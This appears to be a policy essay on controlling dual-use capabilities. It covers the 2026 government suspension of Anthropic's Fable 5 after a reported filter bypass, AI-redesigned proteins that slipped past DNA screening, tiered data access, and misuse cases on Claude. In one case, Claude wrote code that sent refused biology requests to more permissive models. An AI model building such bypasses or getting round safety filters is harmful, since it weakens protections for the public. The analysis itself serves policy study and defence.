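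Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

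The order was an export-control letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but covered every foreign national and identified no military use. The essay also questions whether letting someone query a model counts as exporting it.

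Two weeks later, the government restored some access. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, would regain access to Mythos 5.

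### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest account of the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his statement that a trusted partner had found a way past the filters separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the filters or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks thought any way of reaching the underlying model's hacking abilities was plainly serious, because Anthropic itself had called that model too dangerous for general release.

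Officials may have had a second reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China of gaining access to Mythos, and might have feared that the group would copy it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about Fable. The suspicion had some basis, because outsiders had already gained access to the restricted model in April using information from a data breach. But withdrawing Fable from the public would do little about a leak among the selected partners.

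In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that no other department had to review it. The government has not published the assessment.

### What practitioners objected to

Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. In the terms of RAND's old tests for maps, they were arguing that the information was useful to an attacker but easy to get elsewhere.

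There is evidence for this claim about uplift. When the controls ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find every flaw that Fable had found, as described in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tested could produce it too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with the report and access to the models could check it.

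Katie Moussouris, who advises the Commerce Department on technology and runs a company that helps others handle software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then did several further steps by hand to get scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work. She thinks removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software, so the government's request would hurt defenders whatever its effect on attackers.

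Moussouris also cited two earlier export controls. In 2013 an international agreement on arms exports added controls on "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they covered reports of flaws and help for victims of an attack. She was among the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. In the 1990s, American limits on exporting strong encryption led software makers to ship weak encryption, which attackers then exploited. These precedents show that export controls on security tools can backfire, but not that this one did, since encryption mainly protects its users while an exploit mainly serves attackers.

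Another practitioner, Saxe, argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers gain little from better models because they were already winning. The testers companies hire to break into their networks nearly always succeed. Saxe reasoned that if a shortage of new flaws had been holding attackers back, AI would already have caused a visible surge in break-ins. But defenders have far more work than people to do it, so a hundred AI agents for every engineer could change their position.

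If Saxe is right that attackers do not need new flaws, repairing thousands of them through Glasswing will not stop many attacks. The gain to defenders would then have to come from other work, such as correcting unsafe settings or noticing intruders sooner. The "marked rise" that the NCSC reported in November has made part of Saxe's argument out of date, although those attackers used old flaws, as Saxe would have predicted.

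Some people rejected the government's reading of the report but still thought Anthropic should have complied sooner. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no real bypass, but argued that a government needs the power to have such a model taken offline for good reason and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. That position is reasonable when officials know something the company does not, but it became weaker the longer the order lasted without a published reason.

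Stamos proposed written rules that would limit only a model's ability to build complete, working exploits, because finding flaws had already become easy. Test results support this distinction. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at writing exploits for Firefox, and Kimi K3 fell well short of the best closed models at writing them for Chrome. An attacker who switched to another model would therefore lose the most capability in writing exploits, whereas several other models could do the tasks in Amazon's report.

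### What the withdrawal changed

Nobody has published a measurement of the withdrawal's effect on defenders or attackers. The withdrawal looks like a natural experiment, because defenders around the world lost a capability overnight for reasons unrelated to how well they were using it, but any effect on defenders was probably too small to detect.

Fable had been public for three days when it was withdrawn, and it was unavailable for 19 days. Stamos said defenders were lucky that it had been available so briefly, since few had built anything important on it. He thought that losing Opus 4.8, which many companies relied on, would have caused serious failures worldwide. The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing partners may still have had access to Mythos Preview.

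The backlog of repairs would also have hidden the effect of the withdrawal. Anthropic had thousands of unreported findings, and maintainers had far more reports than they could handle. Three weeks without a better tool for finding flaws would hardly change how many they repaired. Epoch AI's record count for June also does not prove that defenders managed well without the models, because organisations usually publish flaws weeks or months after finding them.

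Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because every customer lost both models at the same time. The partial return of Mythos 5 offered a better comparison, since approved American organisations had it from late June while other partners waited. Researchers could have compared how many flaws each group repaired, but the groups would have differed from the start because the government had chosen the approved organisations as the most important.

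In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote, without giving data, that the order had inconvenienced Chinese developers who copy American models but had not slowed them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5. The security company Brinqa described each month from April to September as "record discovery, flat exploitation". This suggests that attacks using newly published flaws did not jump when Fable appeared or fall when it was withdrawn, but monthly counts could easily miss a change that lasted 19 days.

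The order did have one lasting and visible drawback. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris objects that routine debugging is most of what defenders do, and that those who need help most will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the filter stops, so the size of the burden on defenders is unknown. However, if attackers could get everything the blocked technique offered from Kimi K2.7, the filter provided very little protection in exchange for even a small burden.

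The withdrawal may also have changed which models defenders are willing to rely on. Stamos cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who expects companies, especially foreign ones, to keep an open-weight model in reserve now that the US government can cut off access to an American model without notice. Defenders look for substitutes too, and those may also be worse than the models they lost.

### How much time defenders needed

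By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects. In November, it knew of 629 repairs. Even if all of those repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws had been repaired after more than five months. The real share is probably lower, because some of the repairs must have been for later reports. AISI found that open-weight models are also about five months behind closed ones.

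Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that maintainers repair a given flaw before attackers can exploit it. If at most 39% of flaws are repaired in 164 days, maintainers take at least 11 months on average. If attackers wait about five and a half months for an equivalent model, the chance that maintainers finish first is at most about one in three, however long Anthropic restricts its own model. The chance would be higher if some repairs were never announced, or if attackers had to wait longer, which is plausible for hard targets given how badly Kimi K3 did at attacking Chrome. It would be lower if the estimate included the weeks that users take to install a repair.

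Mozilla, by contrast, needed only weeks to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and browsers normally update themselves, so a head start of even two months was valuable. Glasswing seems to have given an advantage to organisations that own their code, employ people to repair it and can send updates directly to users. The head start helped volunteer projects much less. Giving those projects a stronger model would mostly lengthen their queue of reported flaws, unless the model also checked and repaired them.

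Anthropic expected in June that other developers would have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Stamos expected that even open-weight Chinese models would be well ahead of Mythos within a year. If they are right, by the summer of 2027 anyone will be able to search for the flaws that maintainers have not yet repaired.

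## Preparing for pandemics with research and AI that could be misused

Mozilla could repair Firefox within weeks, but the fastest vaccines ever developed, against Covid-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first Western authorisation. Many poorer countries waited another year or more for enough doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to cut development to 100 days. A released pathogen would still spread during those 100 days, and nobody could recall it.

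A head start of a few months is therefore worth less in biology than in software. It might be long enough to improve a model of how a disease spreads or to rehearse a response, but probably not to develop, test and stockpile a vaccine.

Attackers also face delays. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, however good the AI is. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed despite having money and trained scientists, and nearly all the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed to complete its central tasks, whether or not they used AI.

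Because of these obstacles, governments and companies can control more than just information. An attacker can copy a software exploit for free, but someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs equipment and biological material, which often means ordering DNA from a company. Governments and companies have tried restricting publications, research funding, DNA orders and AI models.

### The H5N1 papers

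In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams to help find out whether that could change.

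Supporters said the experiments would help planners because they suggested that an H5N1 pandemic was possible, which some virologists had doubted, and so gave governments good reason to keep paying for vaccines and stockpiles. Supporters also said the experiments identified genetic changes that laboratories could look for in samples from birds and patients as an early warning.

Critics feared that the papers would show a terrorist or a hostile state how to make such a virus. They also worried that the virus might escape from a laboratory, especially if more laboratories repeated the work. Some also doubted the benefit. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who sat on the US government's advisory board for such research, argued that countries did not monitor bird flu well enough to act on the warning signs.

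In December 2011 the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Vetted researchers and health officials who needed those details would get them separately. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and American laws on exports and freedom of information made it hard to set one up. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

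In March the board reviewed revised versions, which made clear that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiments had not died. It then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Both were out by the end of June.

The outcome did not show which side was right. American health officials published a list of worrying genetic changes in 2012, and flu laboratories still check new viruses for such changes. But a change that matters in one strain may not matter in another, so finding one is a reason to look more closely rather than a prediction. No known attack or outbreak has come from the papers, but even if publication made a rare disaster more likely, fourteen years could easily pass without one.

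### From publication to funding

After the dispute, US policy focused less on what scientists could publish and more on which experiments the government would fund. In 2012 the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding new experiments that might make flu or two dangerous coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It resumed funding in 2017, with a special review for the riskiest projects, and adopted a broader policy in 2024.

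A much stricter policy replaced that one on 20 July 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal health department's preparedness office, says the government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists increased transmissibility and a changed host range among the seven. Under that definition, the government could hardly fund either of the H5N1 studies now.

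The policy still allows scientists to develop vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures, but the exemption may not cover everything vaccine developers need. They want to know whether a vaccine would still work after a virus evolves. One way to find out is to study changes that let the virus escape immunity, but undermining vaccines or immunity is also on the list of seven.

According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the broad categories would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer facilities and better training.

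Some supporters of tighter control also have doubts. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) cites the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy's wording is so uncertain that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

The same article gives the clearest figure for how much research such restrictions have held up. In 2025, while preparing the new policy, the government paused 40 projects that it thought might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and they remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which is an unlikely choice for starting a pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Tuberculosis also kills more than a million people a year, so delaying useful research could lead to many deaths,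 though nobody has shown how much these particular projects would have achieved.

The penalties may also discourage research that the policy allows. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and go five years without new federal money for life sciences, so administrators have a much stronger reason to stop a borderline project than to defend it.

CIDRAP reports that the policy covers only federally supported work for now, though the government will consider ways to manage risky private research. A researcher who loses federal funding can look for a private or foreign sponsor, so the policy could push some experiments into laboratories with less oversight. The policy is also less strict about AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology but have not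 banned it from hazardous projects.

### DNA orders that screening software missed

Scientists routinely order custom DNA from manufacturers. Many manufacturers use software to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens, and staff can investigate any match before shipping. This screening works whichever AI model the customer has used, because it checks the DNA ordered rather than the model's advice.

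In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI could defeat the screening software. They used freely available tools to redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins, so that they might still work but would look unfamiliar to the software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins. With two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, they found that redesigned sequences could pass existing filters.

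The makers of screening software needed to know about the flaw to repair it, but anyone who learned of it could try to exploit it. The team followed the usual cybersecurity practice of keeping a flaw secret until a repair is ready. For ten months they worked confidentially with DNA companies, software makers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop and distribute repairs.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* that October, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The repaired tools caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The remaining 3% matter less than they might seem to, because a protein that looks right on a computer may not work. In follow-up laboratory tests with harmless proteins, a team that included Wittmann found evidence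 that the design tools of the time might not be able to change a protein enough to escape the repaired software and still keep it working.

This head start worked better than the one Project Glasswing gave most open-source projects. Only a few organisations make the screening software, they employ people to maintain it, and they took part in the research from early on. However, better software does not help if a DNA company does not screen its orders.

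A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested four of the repaired tools on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces much shorter than US guidelines then required. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

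The researchers do not expect this to last. All four screening tools depend on some resemblance to known threats, and better design tools could produce working proteins that have hardly any. *Beyond sequence similarity* therefore proposes screening for what a protein would do, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues report that nobody has such a system ready for use, and that it is unclear whether one is possible for very short pieces. Screeners may then have to rely more on who the customer is and what else they have ordered.

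*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly predicts that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years before protein design gradually makes screening less effective. That head start is much longer than a few months, and perhaps long enough to build defences that do not depend on recognising an attacker's order.

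### Graded access to a scientific paper

The team also had to publish a study that other scientists could check without showing attackers how to repeat it. Some people they consulted wanted to publish everything, while others wanted to withhold much more. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce.

The solution was close to what the American advisory board had wanted in 2011. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers based on how dangerous they could be. Researchers who want access say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes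 a duty of confidentiality.

The system also has rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for finding a new custodian if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the running costs. The H5N1 plan failed partly because nobody could set up such an institution within weeks, whereas Horvitz's team had nearly two years and a rich sponsor. Horvitz's team also kept its findings confidential from the start, while Fouchier had described his results at a conference before the board gave its advice.

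Wittmann and colleagues used the same system for the data from their 2026 study. The system would not suit every kind of research. A company that maintains screening software can wait for IBBIS to answer its application, but a health laboratory in the middle of an outbreak may not have time. A committee also cannot prevent approved users from passing on what they receive, although an agreement and a record of who has the data make doing so riskier for the user.

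### Rosalind Biodefense

AI companies can give vetted defenders a stronger tool instead of sharing sensitive findings. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. At the end of May, it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers free access to the model for building defences against epidemics. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the program is open to qualified applicants from any country. Selected US and allied government agencies can also request access for public health and biodefense work.

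The model can be used for very different tasks, as the first partners' plans show.

| Partner | Planned or current work |
|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Testing the model in software that screens DNA orders by function |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Interpreting data and choosing candidates for new medical countermeasures |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Screening altered enzymes for treatments and studying emerging threats |
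| CEPI | Developing vaccines faster, including during the current Ebola outbreak |

OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also invites projects on disease modelling, surveillance and measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as cleaner indoor air. These projects are easy to separate from work that could help an attacker, because none of them requires knowing how to make a virus.

Beneficial and harmful uses of protein engineering are much harder to separate. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that the same kind of tool can design a new toxin or a protein that helps detect a virus or block an infection. OpenAI therefore relies on vetting and monitoring the organisations that do such work, and can narrow or withdraw their access. It forbids approved users to plan or carry out dangerous gain-of-function research as the US government defines it, so the disputed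 definition used in federal funding now also limits what they can ask the model.

OpenAI has announced partners and plans but no results showing whether the programme has made anyone better prepared. Its June plan proposes testing the model in preparedness exercises and measuring whether readiness improves, which would be much more informative than counting partners. The hardest part may come after the model is used, because a promising vaccine candidate still needs laboratory tests, clinical trials and a factory.

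Other schemes would extend vetted access beyond one company's model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers of access for the specialised programs biologists use. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that riskier tools would have stricter access rules, and compares this plan with a proposal in *Science* to control sensitive biological data. Data controls could also limit open-weight models, because developers cannot train on data they do not have, but they would not affect data people have already copied.

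### Biological research on Claude

Anthropic describes five biological cases in its September 2026 report on misuse. It believes it is the first company to publish such evidence from its own service. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. They had evaded its ban on users in their countries, and some disguised their work.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The same research might have helped develop a vaccine, but a military institute was going to carry it out. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

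The operator then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would probably refuse went to more permissive models. This is clear evidence of other models being substituted for Claude, and it took the scientists little effort because the software switched models for them. Claude wrote much of the code for the change because the operator had presented it as a way to fix excessive refusals.

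In another case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the subject of the H5N1 dispute. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked requests for help with this work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models mainly gave clerical help with data, ideas and study design. Losing the stronger models does not seem to have stopped the project, but it probably made Claude's contribution much smaller.

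The filters did not block most of the work in the other three cases. A customer of an illicit reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the findings could also help someone strengthen one. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and one told it to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, so the filter allowed research on new compounds.

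Asking users about their purpose would not fully solve this problem, because they may not know it themselves. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological help should go only to users in trusted programmes, with records that let Anthropic detect misuse. Anthropic may have an interest in this conclusion, since it and its competitors would run the programmes, but the cases support its view that a filter cannot determine intent from the request alone.

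They show much less about how common dangerous work is. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, and most were ordinary civilian science. When such users leave for another model, Anthropic can no longer see what they are doing. If that model is as good as Claude, a refusal may leave the danger unchanged while ending a useful source of warning.

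### What biological filters cost researchers

The same cases could also be evidence that the filters harm legitimate research. If the bird flu researcher only wanted to recognise a dangerous virus earlier, the filters slowed useful work. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's safeguards restrict a wide range of biological questions with both good and bad uses.

No one has published how often such filters block legitimate biologists. In cybersecurity, Campbell and colleagues counted how often models refused students defending networks. A similar study in biology would need experts to judge which blocked requests were safe, and those experts might disagree about many of the important requests.

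Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than dangerous ones, because very few biologists want to hurt anyone. Suppose 10 of 100,000 biology requests are dangerous. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop about 1,000 harmless requests. That might be justified if a single dangerous answer could contribute to a pandemic, but it would not be if the same answer were available from an open-weight model.

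Filters also burden some users more than others. A student asking about cell biology will seldom trigger one, while someone who develops vaccines against dangerous viruses may trigger one every day. Vetted access could help the vaccine developer if the checks are quick and their institution can pass them. A large national laboratory has staff to handle an application, but a small public health laboratory in a poor country may not, even if it would be the first to see a new disease.

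### Estimates of pandemic risk

Nobody can measure how much these controls reduce the risk of a pandemic, because deliberate pandemics are too rare. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with a strong record of predicting world events, to estimate the reduction. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

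| Scenario | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5% means one every 67. In the influenza scenario, safeguards and screening together removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The experts therefore thought that society could have very capable AI without much more danger, as long as it controlled access to models and materials.

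The 0.4% forecast depends on safety measures that are not in place today. The experts assumed that the best models would be closed and would resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that major economies would require DNA companies to screen both customers and orders. But by 2026, anyone could download strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

The experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected models to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecast would put the current risk at 1.5% a year. But experts who thought this skill was years away may have assumed it would arrive with many other advances, such as better laboratory robots, that did not accompany o3.

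Later evidence points the other way. Models passed a written test sooner than forecasters had predicted, but they helped beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial less than predicted. Respondents to the institute's later survey also predicted a smaller rise in outbreaks, but the question was different, so the lower figure does not prove that opinion has changed.

Experience will correct such estimates only slowly. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year and about 86% if it were 1.5%, so a quiet decade would do little to show which estimate was better. The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, and people who chose to work on biosecurity may worry more about such risks than other biologists do.

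The comparison between scenarios is probably more useful than any single percentage, because an expert who is too pessimistic about one scenario may be equally pessimistic about the others. The comparison suggests that controls can matter a great deal even if AI makes biological work much easier. Since open-weight models have weakened the controls on AI, more now depends on DNA companies, whose screening can still stop an attacker who got all their advice from an unmonitored model.

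## Deciding who gets a capability, when and on what conditions

Whoever controls a dual-use capability has no reliable estimate of the risk when deciding who gets it. But they can learn a good deal about what attackers would use instead and what defenders would do with the capability, which is often enough for a sensible decision if they address these questions in a useful order.

### Seven questions

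1. What task will defenders or planners use the capability for?
2. Which parts of it would help attackers but not defenders?
3. What would attackers use instead, and when will they have something as good?
4. How much can defenders finish before then?
5. How many organisations should get it?
6. How will the owner notice misuse?
7. What would lead the owner to widen access or withdraw it?

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that controls water pumps. The developer could define the task as repairing the serious flaws in control software from the five companies that supply most water utilities. Only those five companies would then need the model, instead of thousands of organisations. "Better cybersecurity" would be a less useful definition, because giving the model to almost anyone would serve it.

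The suppliers need a list of flaws and suggested repairs, while an attacker also needs a working exploit. The developer could therefore offer a scanning service that never returns exploits. If the remaining output were useless to attackers, as a forecast of hospital beds would be, the developer could release the service to everyone without considering further questions. But a list of flaws is of some use to attackers, so the developer has to go on to the third question.

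The developer runs the best open-weight model on the same software. It has to test the actual task, because a model can be close behind on one kind of hacking and far behind on another, as Kimi K3 was. If the open-weight model found nearly all the same flaws, restricting the service would achieve little. Suppose instead that it finds a fifth of them and will probably catch up in five months.

The suppliers expect to write and test the repairs in two months. But utilities install updates only during planned shutdowns, and each utility has one every ten months. If the shutdowns are spread evenly across the calendar, only 30% of utilities will have the repairs when attackers catch up. Holding attackers back for another month would protect another 10% of utilities. Paying utilities to schedule their shutdowns earlier might protect far more, but a developer that considered only how long to withhold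 the model would miss this option.

It makes sense to draw up a list of users only at this stage. A developer that starts with the list may favour organisations that are good at applying, which are not necessarily those with the most to repair.

The same questions lead to roughly the rule the US government adopted for chemical plant accident scenarios. That rule gave local planners the scenarios they needed without putting a searchable national list online.

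### Promote, manage or deny by default

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked out a method for matching capabilities to users. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises the method's three approaches.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight |
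| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted users, often in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give a small group the power of a state | A few selected defenders | Leaves most defenders without it |

Even the strictest approach allows some help for defenders. For example, the owner of a very dangerous model could keep it in-house, use it to attack the systems of organisations that had agreed to this, and tell them what weaknesses it found. The organisations would get much of the protection that access to the model would provide.

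IAPS suggests that developers choose an approach by using a model's skill as a stand-in for its risk. It recommends a UK AI Security Institute scale that runs from 0 (no hacking skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5.

This is practical because skill is much easier to test than risk. But a score does not measure how much the model would add to what attackers already have. A model that scores 5 at release will still score 5 a year later, even though an open-weight model may by then be just as good, leaving little to protect. IAPS partly allows for this by preferring promotion once open models have caught up.

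IAPS ranks defenders by criticality (how much other people depend on them) and maturity (how secure they are and how well they could use a new tool). It would give first priority to two groups. "Keystone defenders", such as Apple, Microsoft and the big cloud companies, are both critical and mature. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many power and water companies, are just as critical but would need help. IAPS would put "force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, next. Few people depend on them directly, but they can find flaws in widely used software. Small businesses are usually neither critical nor mature, so they would mostly benefit through their suppliers.

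The ranking is hardest to apply to power and water companies. IAPS also wants anyone who receives an advanced capability to have reasonable security and a record of dealing with incidents, and a small water company may have neither. The developer then has to improve the company's security or give the model to the firm that runs it. Both take longer than signing up a keystone defender such as Microsoft, so a developer in a hurry will tend to serve the keystone defenders first.

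### How many organisations to let in

Every organisation on the list adds some protection and another way for access to leak. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, perhaps through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of n organisations leaks is 0.99ⁿ, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

That gives about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200, roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing before and after it expanded in June 2026.

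Whether an 87% chance of a leak rules out the longer list depends on what the other 150 organisations would do with the capability. Suppose a leak would cause $1 billion of damage. Expanding the list raises the chance of a leak by 47 percentage points, which adds about $470 million of expected damage, or $3.1 million for each new member. The expansion is worthwhile if the average new member prevents more damage than that. A company that supplies software to hundreds of hospitals might prevent that much, but a small consultancy probably would not.

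The damage from a leak depends on how soon attackers would get an equal tool anyway and how quickly their access can be cut off. If they will have an equal tool in five months, a leak gives them at most five months of extra use. If the owner notices a stolen account within a day and closes it, the attacker gets at most a day. A stolen copy of the model would be far worse because nobody could switch it off, but customers who use a model over the internet never hold a copy.

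The calculation also shows that each new member adds less to the chance of at least one leak as the list grows. The 51st member raises that chance by 0.6 percentage points and the 201st by only 0.13, because by then somebody will probably leak anyway. But a second leak would usually do further damage, since it might let in a different attacker, so the risk from adding members usually doesn't shrink as quickly as these figures do.

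The chances may not be independent either. Many members might use the same company to manage their logins, and one break-in there could expose all of them. If that company were the only weak point and had a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of any leak would be 1% rather than 87%, but a break-in would give the attacker all 200 accounts at once.

Other departures from the assumptions make a leak more likely. A longer list is a more attractive target, and members who join later may be less secure. If the 150 newcomers each had a 3% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%.

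Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview within its first month, when Glasswing had about 50 partners. If each partner had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of any leak in that month was about 4%. One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that 1% may be too low.

### Judging single requests

A model still has to respond to each request, including those from people nobody has vetted. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues at Irregular (2026) found that leading models could be badly inconsistent in what they refused. They describe two requests to go through a company's cloud storage, collect files that seemed to contain passwords, and then erase the records of doing so. The requests differed only in their introductions, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

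An attacker can easily change an introduction, so the team proposes judging a request by the actions it involves. Experts rate each request in five ways, shown here with their ratings for the password request.

| Dimension | What the experts estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Medium |
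| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Low |

The developer then decides which combinations to allow. The strictest of the team's sample policies permits only requests with low offensive risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit, so it would rule out the password request however the user introduced it. More permissive policies use all five ratings.

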